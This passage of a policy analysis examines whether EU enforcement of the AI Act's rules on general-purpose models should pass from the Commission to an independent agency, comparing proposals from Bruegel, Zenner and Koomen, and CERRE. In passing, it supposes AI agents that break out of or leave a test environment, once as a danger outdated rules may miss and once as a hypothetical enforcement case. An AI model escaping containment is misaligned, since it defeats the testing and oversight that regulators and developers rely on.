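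Bruegel considers the AI Act less exposed to a Meroni challenge than the DMA, because the Act is mainly a product safety law and its enforcer checks compliance with standards. This argument is convincing for duties such as keeping technical documentation, but less so for the most capable models, for which few agreed standards exist. Bruegel also notes that judging whether companies have reduced systemic risks is complex and may be subjective.

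AMLA will also judge whether a bank's controls match its risks, so EU lawmakers evidently think an agency can make this kind of assessment. But AMLA can rely on detailed technical standards and decades of experience with banks. An AI agency would be legally safer if the Commission first set general criteria for acceptable risk and the agency then applied them to each model. The Act already lets the Commission adopt common rules if the code of practice proves inadequate.

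However, precise criteria can quickly become outdated as models improve. A rule written for last year's dangers may not cover an AI agent that can break out of its test environment. The more closely the law controls the agency to satisfy the Court, the more often the Commission will have to update the rules, and each update gives it another opportunity to help a company.

#### Withdrawal

Taking a widely used model off the market could disable thousands of products that depend on it, including some in hospitals and public services. The decision would also affect employment, prices and relations with the provider's home country, so it comes closest to the kind of economic policy that only the EU institutions may make under Meroni.

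Article 93 makes the problem worse because it sets few conditions. A withdrawal only has to be "necessary and appropriate", without the serious and substantiated concern that the Act requires for risk reduction measures. A law founding an agency would need to add criteria for a withdrawal, such as a serious risk that milder measures cannot control, and require the agency to consider the effect on firms that use the model.

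Lawmakers could let the agency order temporary restrictions on its own, provided it reviews them every three months, as ESMA must with short-selling bans. For a permanent withdrawal, they could require the Commission's endorsement within a few days, on the model of the Single Resolution Board. The commissioners would then make the most politically sensitive decision, but they would have to accept or reject a written proposal and could be required to publish their reasons. This would make it harder to drop a case quietly than it is now.

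#### Fines

ESMA has imposed fines for years, although fining may look like the most political power. AMLA's rules show how lawmakers limit the discretion involved. If a firm seriously breaches its duty to check customers in two or more member states, the starting amount is between €500,000 and either €2 million or 1% of annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a bank with a turnover of €10 billion, the starting amount would be at most €100 million. AMLA then applies fixed coefficients for aggravating and mitigating factors and adds any measurable profit from the breach. The total fine cannot exceed 10% of turnover, or €1 billion for this bank.

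AMLA must also fine a firm if it finds that the firm intentionally or negligently committed a serious, repeated or systematic breach. It could avoid a fine by finding that a breach was not serious, but it would have to justify that finding.

The AI Act sets only a ceiling on fines and lists factors such as the gravity and duration of the breach, so the Commission can choose any amount below the ceiling. If lawmakers gave this power to an agency, they should add a formula like AMLA's, which would also make it harder to reduce a fine to please a foreign government.

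A company appealing against a fine could also argue that the agency's founding law was invalid, so the legal uncertainty would last until the first large case reached the Court, probably several years after the transfer. A careful founding law would keep the agency's other powers in force if the Court annulled one of them, and would provide for the Commission to take over that power until lawmakers replaced it.

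## Bruegel's argument for leaving AI supervision in the Commission for now

Bruegel's March 2026 policy brief argues for independent digital enforcement, but it recommends an agency only for the DSA and advises against moving AI supervision out of the Commission soon. Its main reason is that lawmakers are still changing the AI rules, and the Commission needs the AI Office's experts to help write them. The 2026 amendment has since confirmed that the rules are unsettled. It has also tied AI supervision to the DSA, which makes Bruegel's recommendation harder to carry out.

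### Three laws and three verdicts

In the brief, Mario Mariniello says an agency must improve enforcement and be legally and practically feasible. He thinks independence would generally reduce the risk of biased enforcement, so he compares laws by how much their enforcement would benefit and the drawbacks of separating it from the Commission. He leaves out competition law because moving its enforcement out of the Commission would require a treaty change.

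| | Gain from independence | Cost of separation | Legal risk | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMA | Less biased enforcement | High, because enforcement overlaps with competition policy | Highest | Not now |
| DSA | Largest, because political pressure is greatest | Low, because the duties are stable | Reduced by Commission guidance | Create an agency |
| AI Act | Not assessed separately | High while the rules are changing | Lower than for the DMA | Perhaps later |

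The Digital Markets Act (DMA) grew out of the Commission's competition cases, and some of the duties it imposes help the competition department directly. For example, the companies it covers must tell the Commission about planned acquisitions. If a separate agency enforced the DMA, much of this cooperation would be lost, and the agency and the Commission might each bring a case against a company for the same conduct.

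The result for the DSA was different, partly because of the dispute over free speech. In July 2025 the staff of the US House Judiciary Committee called the DSA a "foreign censorship threat" in a report. In January 2026 President Karol Nawrocki vetoed Poland's law implementing it, warning of "administrative censorship". Mariniello also expects the DSA's text to stay as it is. The Commission fills in the details through guidelines on elections and the protection of minors, a code of conduct on disinformation, and rules for auditors. This guidance narrows the discretion an agency would have.

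His ranking of political pressure is a judgement, and the evidence is mixed. The reports that the Commission delayed fines to avoid American retaliation are about the DMA and competition law, not the DSA.

For the AI Act, Mariniello's argument has three steps:

1. The rules are changing quickly. The Commission's 2021 proposal contained no rules on GPAI models, and lawmakers rushed them in after the release of ChatGPT. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the Act before all of it had taken effect.
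2. The AI Office helps to write the Commission's proposals. If its experts left, the quality of those proposals could fall significantly.
3. For now, this loss outweighs the benefit of independence. It may no longer do so once the rules are more stable.

Mariniello had taken a different view five months earlier in Bruegel's *It is time for an independent European Digital Authority* (2025). He already recognised that an agency would have less influence on new laws, but concluded that political pressure outweighed "any downsides of stripping the Commission of its digital enforcement powers", including those under the AI Act. The Commission proposed its amendment two months later, which may explain why his view changed. The AI Act therefore seems to be a close case even for Bruegel.

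### Would the Commission lose its experts?

The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents raised the question of whether the AI Act covers tests inside a company's laboratory. The officials who read the companies' answers know what went wrong and which records a developer can produce. If lawmakers want to settle the question, these officials can help write the new rule while they work in the Commission, whereas from an agency they could send an opinion that the Commission could ignore.

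Bruegel also cites a 2016 paper in which Kovacic and Mariniello warned that a separate regulator may have less say over new laws, which can affect markets more than any of its cases.

Lawmakers could reduce both losses. They could require the Commission to consult the agency before proposing changes to the AI Act and to publish the agency's answer. They could also let the agency draft technical standards for the Commission to adopt, as ESMA and AMLA do. The Commission could keep some AI policy staff, since only about half of the Office works on model safety or on regulation and compliance. But few engineers can test the most capable models, and the two bodies would compete for them.

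People who both write and enforce a law may be reluctant to admit that it works badly. CERRE's *EU Regulation and Institutions for Digital Competitiveness* (2025) recommends separate teams within the Commission for legislation, enforcement, evaluation and industrial strategy. CERRE is a Brussels think tank, and Zenner and Koomen point out that its members include several companies that an EU digital agency would supervise.

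Separate teams would limit the conflict of interest and keep the experts in the Commission, but they would not stop commissioners from delaying a fine. CERRE also suggests a more ambitious reform, splitting the Commission into a geopolitical executive, an impartial regulator and a body for the internal market.

### Accountability to voters

The European Parliament can question commissioners and force the whole Commission to resign. It would have less control over an agency whose head it could not remove. Mariniello accepted in 2025 that more autonomy may mean less accountability, but in the brief he presents distance from voters partly as an advantage, because officials who do not depend on elections find it easier to take decisions that benefit society but hurt a particular group.

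Stéphanie Yon-Courtin, a French liberal MEP, replies that national competition authorities are already independent of their governments in every EU country, while a political body makes the decisions at EU level. She wants an authority that "wouldn't flinch when Trump calls", according to her political group, Renew Europe (2026).

Parliament as a whole is more cautious. The European Parliament's *Competition policy* (2026), a resolution based on Yon-Courtin's report, asks the Commission to assess the merits of a separate competition authority, including how that authority would answer to Parliament. The resolution does not cover AI supervision.

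The Commission's own accountability is also limited. *Political Accountability of the Commission for its Competition Policy*, a study for the S&D Group in the European Parliament, found that laws, courts and administrative checks do little to constrain the Commission in this field. It recommends that Parliament do more to hold the Commission to account.

Independence is harder to justify for an AI supervisor than for competition authorities, which apply rules that courts have interpreted for decades, because the AI Act does not define acceptable risk. In a speech published by France's Autorité de la concurrence (2026), an official who had also worked at the European Central Bank said that independent authorities are particularly effective when they have a clearly defined mandate and carry out technical policies. The AI Act does not yet give its supervisor such a mandate for the most capable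 models. If lawmakers defined acceptable risk more clearly, an independent supervisor would make fewer political choices, and its distance from voters would matter less.

### Cost

Bruegel estimates that a DSA agency would need 200 to 250 staff to supervise the 21 largest platforms and search engines, or about ten per company. At the same ratio, an agency supervising ten model providers would need about 100. The AI Office's two main teams for this work had 72 people in July, and they also had other tasks. Supervising models well would therefore require more staff, whether in the Commission or in an independent agency. Independence would mainly add the cost of the agency's own administration and of the transition.

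Bertuzzi (2026) reports in the Euronews article *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say* that governments are reluctant to pay for a costly new EU body. The Commission also has little room to expand its own teams. It follows a "stable staffing principle" and handles extra work by moving existing staff, according to its *Follow-up to the European Parliament of 8 May 2025 on competition policy* (2025).

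Fees from companies could solve the problem, but the Commission has been unwilling to extend them. In July 2025 Virkkunen ruled out a fee for DMA supervision, although Germany and members of Parliament had lobbied for one, according to Reuters' *No plans to get Big Tech to pay digital law compliance costs* (2025). The DSA already has such a fee, so a DSA agency would start with an income, while an AI agency would have fee income only if lawmakers introduced a fee. This difference supports Bruegel's conclusion that the two laws should be treated differently, though Bruegel does not list it among its reasons.

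Zenner and Koomen answer the cost objection by proposing to convert an existing body, HaDEA, which already has offices and departments for accounting and personnel. This would save some money, but the agency would still need investigators and engineers. Zenner and Koomen themselves expect fiscally conservative governments to resist.

### The positions of the Commission and governments

The Commission has mostly defended its record in public. At her hearing in Parliament in November 2024, Ribera said that checks and balances within the Commission would keep enforcement independent (Crofts, Hirst and colleagues, 2024, *Ribera pledges ‘independent’ EU enforcement and recusal on conflicts*). A year later, she accused the United States of using trade talks to blackmail the Commission.

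In 2026 the Commission cited its €120 million DSA fine against X as proof of its determination. Its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on European technological sovereignty* (2026) promises that the Commission will keep enforcing the DSA "rigorously, fairly, and with full transparency". The fine shows that the Commission is willing to confront an American company, but it doesn't show whether the Commission has delayed other cases or failed to open them.

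Bruegel finds that governments have been less willing than Parliament to create independent EU enforcers. Portugal put a single EU digital regulator on the agenda for a meeting of digital ministers from 13 countries in October 2025 (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU single digital regulator on agenda at meeting of 13 European ministers*). In their joint statement, the ministers asked for stronger coordination between regulators but did not mention the idea of a single regulator (D9+, 2025, *Lisbon Declaration*). By late November, Portugal was instead raising the question of how to fund national regulators (Council of the EU, 2025, *Funding model of the national regulatory authority considering expanded digital responsibilities*).

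National interests explain some of this reluctance. Zenner and Koomen cite Ireland, which wants to remain host to the American platforms, and Germany, which defends the powers of its federal government and states. Governments also complain about weak enforcement, and French president Emmanuel Macron has blamed the Commission for its reluctance to tackle large American companies. But a government that wants a tougher supervisor for Google may be less willing to support an agency that could investigate its own companies, such as Mistral in France.

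### Will the rules have settled by 2028?

Zenner and Koomen reply to Bruegel that the rules will have settled by the time an agency exists. They want to create the agency as part of the EU's next long-term budget, which runs from 2028 to 2034. By 2028, the relevant parts of the AI Act will have been in force for two years. Koomen told Bertuzzi that the next opportunity would come only seven years later.

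The deadline is less strict than Koomen suggests. The EU proposed AMLA in 2021 and adopted its founding law in 2024, in the middle of a budget period. But governments may find it easier to pay for a new body while they are negotiating the whole budget.

The time it takes to build an agency strengthens the point about timing. Bruegel expects a DSA agency to take three to four years to set up. If an AI agency took as long and lawmakers adopted its founding law in 2028, it would start supervising models in 2031 or 2032. Whether the rules are stable by then matters more than whether they are stable in 2026.

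Two years in force will not necessarily make the rules stable, however. Lawmakers amended the AI Act less than a year after the duties for model providers took effect. The amendment dealt mainly with AI systems and left those duties largely alone, which helps Zenner and Koomen's case, but further changes are likely:

- The Commission plans a broad review of EU digital law, the Digital Fitness Check, for early 2027. The ministers in Lisbon asked for it to be ambitious.
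- In December 2025 ministers backed the Commission's simplification plans but still had concerns about the AI Act, as Tar (2025), in *EU digital simplification package needs to lead to clearer rules, ministers urge*, reported.
- In November 2026 Virkkunen announced that she would pursue a "thorough regulatory deep cleaning" of digital law, according to European Commission's *Executive Vice-President Virkkunen updates Council and Parliament on simplification, implementation and enforcement*.

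The same review could reopen the DSA, which Bruegel treats as stable. The DMA may be the most settled of the three, since the Commission concluded in April 2026 that it did not need amending for now.

Unsettled rules also create a problem that Bruegel does not discuss. The Meroni doctrine requires precise criteria, and in 2028 lawmakers would have to write those criteria for models that companies might release in 2032. This seems a better reason to wait than the loss of expertise, which a duty to consult the agency would partly make up for.

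### What the start of enforcement changes

Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years. That supports Bruegel's advice not to transfer staff now, because a reorganisation would distract a small team.

The start of enforcement also weakens Bruegel's comparison. When Mariniello wrote the brief, the Commission could not yet fine a model provider, so there was little reason to press it over a particular AI case. The Commission has since sent formal questions to OpenAI and Anthropic and may open proceedings against them. If Washington objects as strongly as it did to the fines on Apple and Google, independence would matter more under the AI Act than it seemed to in March.

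The Commission's motives may also become harder to judge. AP described the new enforcement team as part of a "tech sovereignty" strategy that combines regulation with economic ambition. American companies could cite this if they believed the Commission was punishing them to help European rivals.

### Does working under one roof help?

Commission officials often defend the current arrangement by saying that it helps to have related teams in one institution. Zenner and Koomen reply that the AI Office and the DSA and DMA teams have struggled to coordinate on shared problems such as deepfakes, but they give no details.

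In January 2026, sexualised deepfakes made with the AI model Grok flooded the social network X. Bruegel notes that the risk assessment X sent the Commission in August 2025 did not mention this danger. The case is little evidence of how coordination works today, because the AI Office did not yet have its enforcement powers then.

Zenner and Koomen also want to put the enforcers of all three laws in a single agency, so they evidently see value in keeping them together. They object to combining enforcement with lawmaking and trade policy.

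The 2026 amendment creates a coordination problem for Bruegel's recommendation. Because the AI Office now also supervises AI inside the largest platforms, an agency that took over only the DSA would have to examine the same platforms separately from the Commission. Euronews reported that the EU has placed ChatGPT under the DSA's strictest rules, so OpenAI would answer for ChatGPT to both the agency under the DSA and the Commission under the AI Act.

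Bruegel mentions the amendment, then still a proposal, only as a sign that the rules are changing. Lawmakers could avoid the split by having the agency supervise the AI systems inside large platforms and leaving models with the Commission. But Google would then have one supervisor for its Gemini model and another for the AI features that use it in Google Search. So if the EU creates a DSA agency, it will have to decide how much AI supervision to move at the same time, whether or not the rules on models have settled.

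## Proposals for a single digital enforcement agency

In September 2026 Kai Zenner and Maria Koomen published a detailed plan for taking AI supervision out of the Commission. A single EU agency would enforce the rules on GPAI models, online platforms and digital markets. The people who decide on fines would have strong protection against political pressure, but the Commission would still choose which models fall under the stricter rules. The plan also requires more legislation than is apparent from its summary. CERRE, a Brussels think tank, has been developing a similar idea since 2022.

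### Three steps

Zenner and Koomen count 171 EU digital laws and 315 EU-level bodies, which hold 597 mandates to govern, implement or enforce those laws. The Commission holds about a third of the mandates, but only 18 of its mandates are for enforcement, and they cover just 12 laws.

This count has little bearing on GPAI models, whose providers already have a single supervisor. For these models, the case for the plan depends on its other main criticism, that the Commission enforces the law while negotiating with the home governments of the companies it supervises.

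They propose three steps:

1. In 2027 the EU would set up a Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, where existing EU bodies would coordinate their work.
2. During the EU budget for 2028 to 2034, lawmakers would turn the European Health and Digital Executive Agency (HaDEA) into a Digital Enforcement Agency that can investigate and fine companies.
3. Later, member states would change the EU treaties to give this agency, and similar bodies for cybersecurity, telecoms and competition, a firmer legal basis.

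The forum would copy a British one of the same name, in which the regulators for financial services, data protection, communications and competition publish a joint yearly plan. The EU version would bring together the AI Board, the European Data Protection Board and the equivalent groups for platforms, digital markets, cybersecurity, telecoms, competition and finance. The Commission would chair it without a vote. The European Data Protection Supervisor has offered to run the secretariat, according to Zenner and Koomen, so there would be no new leadership post for governments to compete for.

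The forum's members would share information, look for conflicts between laws and write joint guidance. For example, if data protection authorities and the AI Office disagreed about the same training data, the forum could help them agree on an approach. It could not bind either side, and the Commission would keep all its powers over model providers.

Zenner and Koomen call the steps "a strict sequence" because the forum would build the trust and shared methods that the agency needs. But if the forum starts in 2027 and the new budget in January 2028, governments would be negotiating the agency's funding before the forum had produced much. The forum would also be a weak test of the case for an agency, since Zenner and Koomen argue that even its failure would show where the EU needs independent enforcement.

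The third step requires every government to agree and every member state to ratify the result, and Zenner and Koomen call its political prospects an open question. The agency could supervise models without this step because it would already be operating under the current treaties.

### From HaDEA to an enforcement agency

HaDEA manages EU spending on health, digital technology, industry and space. Its predecessor began with health and food safety in 2005 and took on consumer and agricultural programmes in 2014. The Commission gave HaDEA its present tasks in 2021. Zenner and Koomen doubt that it will survive the next budget in its current form. They chose it for their proposal partly because no group of governments or specialists has a strong interest in keeping it as it is, and because its staff know the Commission and the national authorities.

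The new agency would enforce the AI Act, the DMA and the DSA. It would also enforce the GDPR and the Data Act (which covers access to data and switching between cloud providers), but only in cross-border cases where national enforcement has failed. Its staff would work in four areas: the conduct of the largest technology companies, online safety, GPAI models and data processing, and democratic integrity.

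An executive board would decide on breaches and fines. It would have a chair and five full-time members, no two of them from the same member state. The Commission would draw up a shortlist, Parliament would approve the candidates and the Council would appoint them. A Commission representative would attend without a vote.

The chair would serve a five-year term, renewable once, and could lose the post only for serious misconduct or for no longer meeting the conditions of the job. Serving politicians and Commission officials at head-of-unit level or above could not apply. Candidates would need long experience of law enforcement, including at least six years in a national leadership position.

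This is far more protection than the head of the AI Office has, but there are several gaps:

- The ban on political candidates covers only people who hold such a post now, so a commissioner could resign and then apply.
- Few national authorities have enforced AI rules for long, so the chair would probably come from competition, data protection or financial regulation.
- Zenner and Koomen do not propose a waiting period before board members can join a company they supervised. AMLA, whose board they take as a model, has one of 18 months.
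- They list four safeguards for independence, covering appointments, funding, court review and outside experts. An explicit ban on instructions in individual cases is not among them, although lawmakers could easily copy AMLA's.

### A case under the new rules

Suppose the agency suspected that a model provider had ignored signs that its AI agents could leave a test environment. The case would go as follows:

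1. The agency opens an investigation on its own initiative, or after a referral from a national authority or the Commission.
2. Its staff and national officials, working as a joint supervisory team, request documents, inspect premises and question employees.
3. The founding law sets a deadline for each stage. Zenner and Koomen take as their model the 12 to 15 months that new procedural rules allow for cross-border GDPR cases.
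4. If the agency misses a deadline, it must notify an independent oversight board. If the delay continues, the case goes to a Board of Appeal, which can set a binding date for completion. If the delay is unjustified, the Board can refer the matter to the EU's General Court.
5. The executive board decides whether the company broke the law and how much to fine it.
6. The company can appeal to the Board of Appeal, then to the General Court and finally to the Court of Justice.

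The deadlines would make it harder to hold back a finished case until a trade deal is safe, as the Commission reportedly did with Google. They would do less to make the agency open cases. A referral could trigger a deadline, but the agency could ignore a problem that no authority had referred to it without missing one.

Fifteen months is also long enough for a provider to replace the model before the agency reaches a decision. The founding law would therefore need to let the agency restrict a dangerous model while it investigates.

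Appeals could take much longer than the investigation. Zenner and Koomen point out that the Google Shopping case lasted more than seven years from the Commission's decision to the final dismissal of Google's appeal. The Board of Appeal would add another stage before the courts. Zenner and Koomen hope a specialised digital chamber at the General Court would make up the time, but the Board would need strict deadlines of its own. Its role would also be awkward, because it could order the agency to finish a case quickly and then have to judge whether the agency had investigated it properly.

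### Fees

The agency would have its own lines in the EU budget, which the Commission could not cut by itself, and would charge fees to the companies it supervises. It would take over the existing DSA fee, which Zenner and Koomen put at 0.05% of a company's worldwide net income, and lawmakers would add fees under the other laws.

The DSA fee alone would not be enough to fund a single digital enforcement agency. The Commission collected €58 million from the fee, according to a 2025 Euronews report that Zenner and Koomen cite. AMLA plans to have 432 staff and expects to spend €96 million in 2028. At the same cost per person, an agency with 470 staff would need about €104 million a year, so the fee would cover a little over half.

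A fee based on net income would also be a poor way to charge AI companies, because a loss-making provider would pay nothing, however risky its models. Lawmakers could instead base the fee on turnover or on the computing power a company uses for training.

### How the plan reaches 450 to 500 staff

Zenner and Koomen assume ten staff for each company, a ratio they take from AMLA, and apply it separately to each of the agency's four areas.

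| Area | Laws | Companies | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct of the largest technology companies | DMA | 7 | 70 |
| Online safety | DSA | 17–18 | 180 |
| GPAI models and data processing | AI Act, Data Act, GDPR | 10–14 | 140 |
| Democratic integrity | Parts of the DSA and GDPR | 7–8 | 80 |
| Total | | 20–24 different companies | 470 |

The area totals add up to between 41 and 47 companies because many companies are counted in more than one area. About 40 people would supervise a company that falls in all four areas, as Google probably would.

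The 140 staff for models and data would be about twice as many as the AI Office's two main teams for model supervision had in July. But the estimate has several weaknesses:

- It uses the top of the range. With ten companies instead of 14, the model area would have 100 staff.
- The 140 would also enforce the Data Act and the GDPR, so not all of them would work on AI models.
- The estimate seems to count only the largest model providers. In August the AI Office wrote to more than 30 other companies about their training data, and somebody would have to supervise those too.
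- AMLA's ratio is a doubtful guide. It will have 432 staff for 40 directly supervised firms, but many of them will oversee national supervisors or coordinate financial intelligence units, so fewer than ten will work on each firm.

Zenner and Koomen expect about 350 people to move from the Commission's enforcement teams, so the agency would have to recruit only 100 to 150. They note that the 350 is a planned figure, and the Commission would first have to hire many of these people. They write that it has 76% fewer staff than it needs to supervise the DMA. Some existing officials would also prefer to stay at the Commission. The agency could easily need twice as many new recruits as the plan assumes.

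### What national authorities would keep

National authorities would still handle domestic cases. The agency could step in only if a case crossed borders, if it posed a systemic risk to the whole EU or, under the GDPR and the Data Act, if the Commission formally found that national enforcement had failed. The founding law would set rules for allocating cases so that companies could not choose the more lenient supervisor.

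This would change little for GPAI models, which national authorities do not supervise. It matters more for AI systems, where the plan is unclear. A hiring tool sold in ten countries is a cross-border product, so the agency could presumably take it over. But the staffing estimate covers only 20 to 24 large companies, so the agency would have nobody to examine thousands of such tools. Lawmakers would need a narrower test, such as a minimum number of countries combined with strong evidence of harm.

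Zenner and Koomen do not say who would supervise chatbots such as ChatGPT, which the 2026 amendment put under the AI Office. Since they want to transfer the Commission's enforcement of the AI Act to a single agency, supervision of these chatbots should logically move too.

National officials would join the teams that supervise the largest companies day to day, as at AMLA. Some would come from less independent authorities than others. The DSA requires the "complete independence" of the national authorities that enforce it (Verfassungsblog, 2025), but Hungary's market surveillance authority for AI is a government minister. The founding law should therefore require seconded officials to follow only the agency's instructions while they work on a case.

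### What the Commission would keep

The Commission would continue to designate companies and models under all three main laws. For AI, it would decide which GPAI models pose systemic risk and therefore fall under the stricter duties. Zenner and Koomen argue that separating designation from enforcement keeps political decisions about the scope of the rules separate from technical decisions about individual cases.

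The separation between the Commission and the agency would work better for some providers than for others. The most capable American models probably exceed the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations, so the Act already presumes that they pose systemic risk. The Commission could exempt one only by accepting its provider's argument that the model does not pose such a risk, which would attract attention. If the US government wanted to stop a fine against OpenAI, it would have to put pressure on an agency that has no role in trade policy.

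Designation leaves more room to favour a European company whose model falls just below the threshold, because the Commission could simply not designate the model. A government that wanted to protect its national champion would therefore still have a reason to lobby the Commission.

Lawmakers could reduce this risk without giving the agency the power to designate. They could let the agency recommend designations and require the Commission, within a fixed time, to accept each recommendation or publish its reasons for refusing. Zenner and Koomen do not propose this, although it would fit well with their deadlines for the agency.

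The Commission's power to find that national enforcement has failed is also political, because such a finding embarrasses a government. This power would affect GPAI models only indirectly. If a national data protection authority failed to examine how a company trained its model, the agency could not take over the case under the GDPR until the Commission agreed that enforcement had failed.

Zenner and Koomen rate the agency as a full solution to foreign pressure on enforcement. It would be a large improvement for investigations and fines, but a more accurate rating would be "largely", which they give it on accountability, fragmentation and resources.

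### How much new legislation the plan needs

On their first page, Zenner and Koomen promise "no standalone legislative proposal" and no new EU agency, but they later explain that the change would require a founding law under Article 114 TFEU and amendments to the DMA, the DSA, the AI Act, the GDPR and the Data Act.

The two statements are compatible only if "standalone" means that the founding law would be part of the wider budget package. Even then, Parliament and the Council would have to adopt it. The law would also create a new kind of legal body, because an executive agency cannot enforce rules against companies. The EU would save mainly on offices and administration, but it would have to find other managers for HaDEA's current programmes.

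In their comparison of reform proposals, Zenner and Koomen list legislative change as a requirement for CERRE's proposed agency, but their own plan needs much the same change.

If the agency is linked to the budget, governments that would reject a new body on its own might accept it as part of a larger reorganisation. But the seven-year budget needs the agreement of every government, whereas a law under Article 114 needs only a qualified majority. A government that opposes the agency, as Ireland might, could use its budget veto to demand concessions.

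Each of the five amendments also gives lawmakers and lobbyists a chance to reopen the rules themselves. Changes to the GDPR would be especially contentious, and a dispute over them could delay the transfer of AI supervision.

### A broad agency or a specialised one

An agency that supervised only AI would need a founding law and changes to the AI Act, but not to the other four laws. Whether it would supervise AI better depends on what the EU does about platforms.

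A broad agency would keep a company's models, chatbots and platforms under one supervisor. Zenner and Koomen count 10 to 14 companies in the model area, of which 8 to 10 also fall into other areas.

A single agency would have more secure funding, because it could charge platforms, app stores and search engines as well as a dozen AI companies. Smaller agencies also spend a larger share of their budget on personnel, finance and legal departments.

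Model specialists would be a minority in a broad agency, at most 140 of 470 staff. The same six board members would decide about app store fees, election disinformation and models that might help someone make a biological weapon. Zenner and Koomen want board members with expertise from the relevant fields, but with six seats for four areas, perhaps one or two members would understand AI safety.

American officials and some European politicians attack the DSA as censorship, so they would have a reason to weaken any agency that enforces it. A budget cut could then reduce the number of engineers who test AI models. A company fined under the DMA could also disrupt AI supervision if it persuaded the Court to annul part of the agency's founding law.

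If the EU creates a platform agency anyway, it makes sense to include AI. If the aim is only to protect model supervision from political pressure, a specialised agency would be quicker to legislate for and would keep model testing at the centre of its work. A broad agency could reduce the main drawbacks with a separate AI division that has a protected budget and a board seat reserved for someone with experience of testing advanced models.

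The plan's schedule may be too early for AI. Zenner and Koomen expect the AI rules to have settled by 2028, while Bruegel wants the Commission to keep supervising AI until the rules settle.

### CERRE's European Digital Agency

CERRE, whose members include companies, regulators and universities, first described its version in *Improving Institutional Design to Better Supervise Digital Platforms* (de Streel and Monti, 2022). De Streel and Monti suggested that a "European Platform Authority" might eventually enforce the DMA and the DSA against the largest platforms, as an option to consider once the Commission had some experience with the two laws. The EU had not yet adopted the AI Act, and the proposal did not cover AI models.

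Their reasons were similar to those in the current debate. They argued that a more geopolitical Commission might appear to put strategy ahead of effective enforcement, and that an agency could avoid friction between Commission departments with competing priorities. They also wanted the agency to have a "geek" work culture instead of a bureaucratic one.

By November 2025 CERRE was proposing a "European Digital Agency" to supervise the largest companies, alongside a digital regulator in each country. Each country's regulator could develop out of its telecoms regulator and the authority that enforces the DSA. The model was the European Central Bank's supervision of large banks.

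The latest proposal, CERRE's *A More Coherent EU Digital Rulebook* (June 2026), includes the AI Act among the laws a single agency could enforce.

| | Zenner and Koomen | CERRE, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | HaDEA | The EU groups of telecoms regulators and of national DSA authorities |
| Laws | AI Act, DMA, DSA, and parts of the GDPR and Data Act | All digital laws that the Commission enforces, and some powers of EU networks of regulators |
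| Decisions | Chair and five full-time members | A small executive board with extensive powers, and a management board of national regulators' heads |
| Appointments | Commission shortlist, then Parliament and the Council | Member states appoint the executive board, and Parliament confirms |
| National authorities | Existing ones keep domestic cases | Merged digital regulators supervise smaller firms, handle complaints and monitor compliance |
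| Industry | Pays fees | Has seats on a stakeholder committee |

CERRE's plan would do more about uneven national enforcement, since it would also reorganise the national authorities. That would require 27 national reforms, and countries have already struggled to appoint their authorities under the AI Act. CERRE also mentions a less drastic version, in which the EU creates the agency and national regulators cooperate more closely instead of merging.

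The national mergers would not improve model supervision. CERRE lists the AI Act as one of several laws to transfer and does not describe how the agency would test models or judge systemic risks. Telecoms regulators know how to regulate large networks and market power, but most have little experience with the safety of advanced AI.

The governing structure also gives national authorities more influence. Their heads would sit on the management board in a personal capacity and take part in key decisions. A regulator who depends on their government for reappointment may still find it hard to vote against a company that the government wants to protect. Zenner and Koomen's smaller board offers better protection against this pressure in individual cases.

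CERRE is stronger on the limits of independence. It argues that enforcement always involves some policy choices, so politicians need a legitimate way to communicate their priorities to the regulator without interfering in cases. For GPAI models, elected lawmakers could use such a channel to define acceptable risk. CERRE also wants the founding law to prevent the agency from making major policy trade-offs.

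### Companies that pay for the research

Several companies that the agency would supervise are CERRE members and supported this work. Meta, Microsoft, Huawei, Airbnb and Booking.com supported the 2022 report. Amazon, Apple, Booking.com, Microsoft and Qualcomm supported or contributed to the 2025 paper. *Charting a European Path to Competitiveness* (Meyers, de Streel and Manganelli, 2026), a later CERRE publication that Zenner and Koomen cite for the agency proposal, lists the same five companies among its supporters. For the June report, CERRE lists input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft.

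CERRE states that it runs its projects with strict academic independence and that the companies bear no responsibility for the results. It also discusses its drafts with regulators, EU institutions and civil society. There is no public evidence that a company shaped the agency proposal.

De Streel and Monti themselves expected regulated firms to prefer a formally independent agency. A single regulator would cut the cost of dealing with many authorities, and an independent one would make decisions more predictable for companies that fear punishment for political reasons. The firms' support would not make the idea wrong, but details that favour them, such as their seats on the stakeholder committee, deserve close scrutiny.

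CERRE's regulator members also have an interest in its proposals. Its 2025 paper, supported by the telecoms regulators of Ireland and Greece, suggests that telecoms regulators could grow into the new national digital regulators.

### Lighter proposals

Other proposals leave enforcement where it is and try to coordinate it better. *Creating the Space for Competitive & Resilient Digital Europe*, by Ryan, Kuzev and Kartte, suggests a taskforce of chief enforcement officers from across the Commission. It would need no new law and take no powers from any department. But the taskforce would pursue objectives set by the Commission's political leaders, and the paper presents it as a way to put pressure on large American and Chinese companies. The taskforce might make enforcement faster and more coherent, but it would also tie enforcement more closely to foreign policy, which supporters of an independent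 AI Office want to avoid.

The European Data Protection Supervisor has started a Digital Clearinghouse 2.0, in which regulators exchange information and plan joint guidance. It first met in January 2026 but has no legal basis, and Zenner and Koomen's forum would give it one. In 2019, a German expert commission proposed an agency that would collect information about digital markets but have no enforcement powers.

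These ideas would cost less than a new agency and carry less legal risk. They could help the AI Office learn from data protection and competition authorities, but the commissioners would still decide on fines against model providers.

### Reactions up to December 2026

The paper received some press coverage on the day it appeared, mostly based on what its authors said. Bertuzzi reported that earlier attempts to centralise digital enforcement had met strong opposition, but quoted no official response to this proposal.

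El Periódico's *Europa tiene un problema para aplicar sus leyes digitales* (2026) wrongly reported that the agency would centralise enforcement of almost 200 laws. The plan covers five. MLex's *EU needs a new central agency to enforce its digital rules* (2026) reported that the agency could build on the European Data Protection Supervisor and follow the British forum, but that describes the proposed cooperation forum, which could not impose fines.

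As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have responded publicly. In its summary of Virkkunen's annual report, published on 4 November, it calls enforcement a priority and promises further simplification but does not mention an agency. This omission is weak evidence of opposition, because the report covers the year to the end of July, before the paper came out. The Commission's earlier defence of its enforcement record suggests it sees no need for a transfer.

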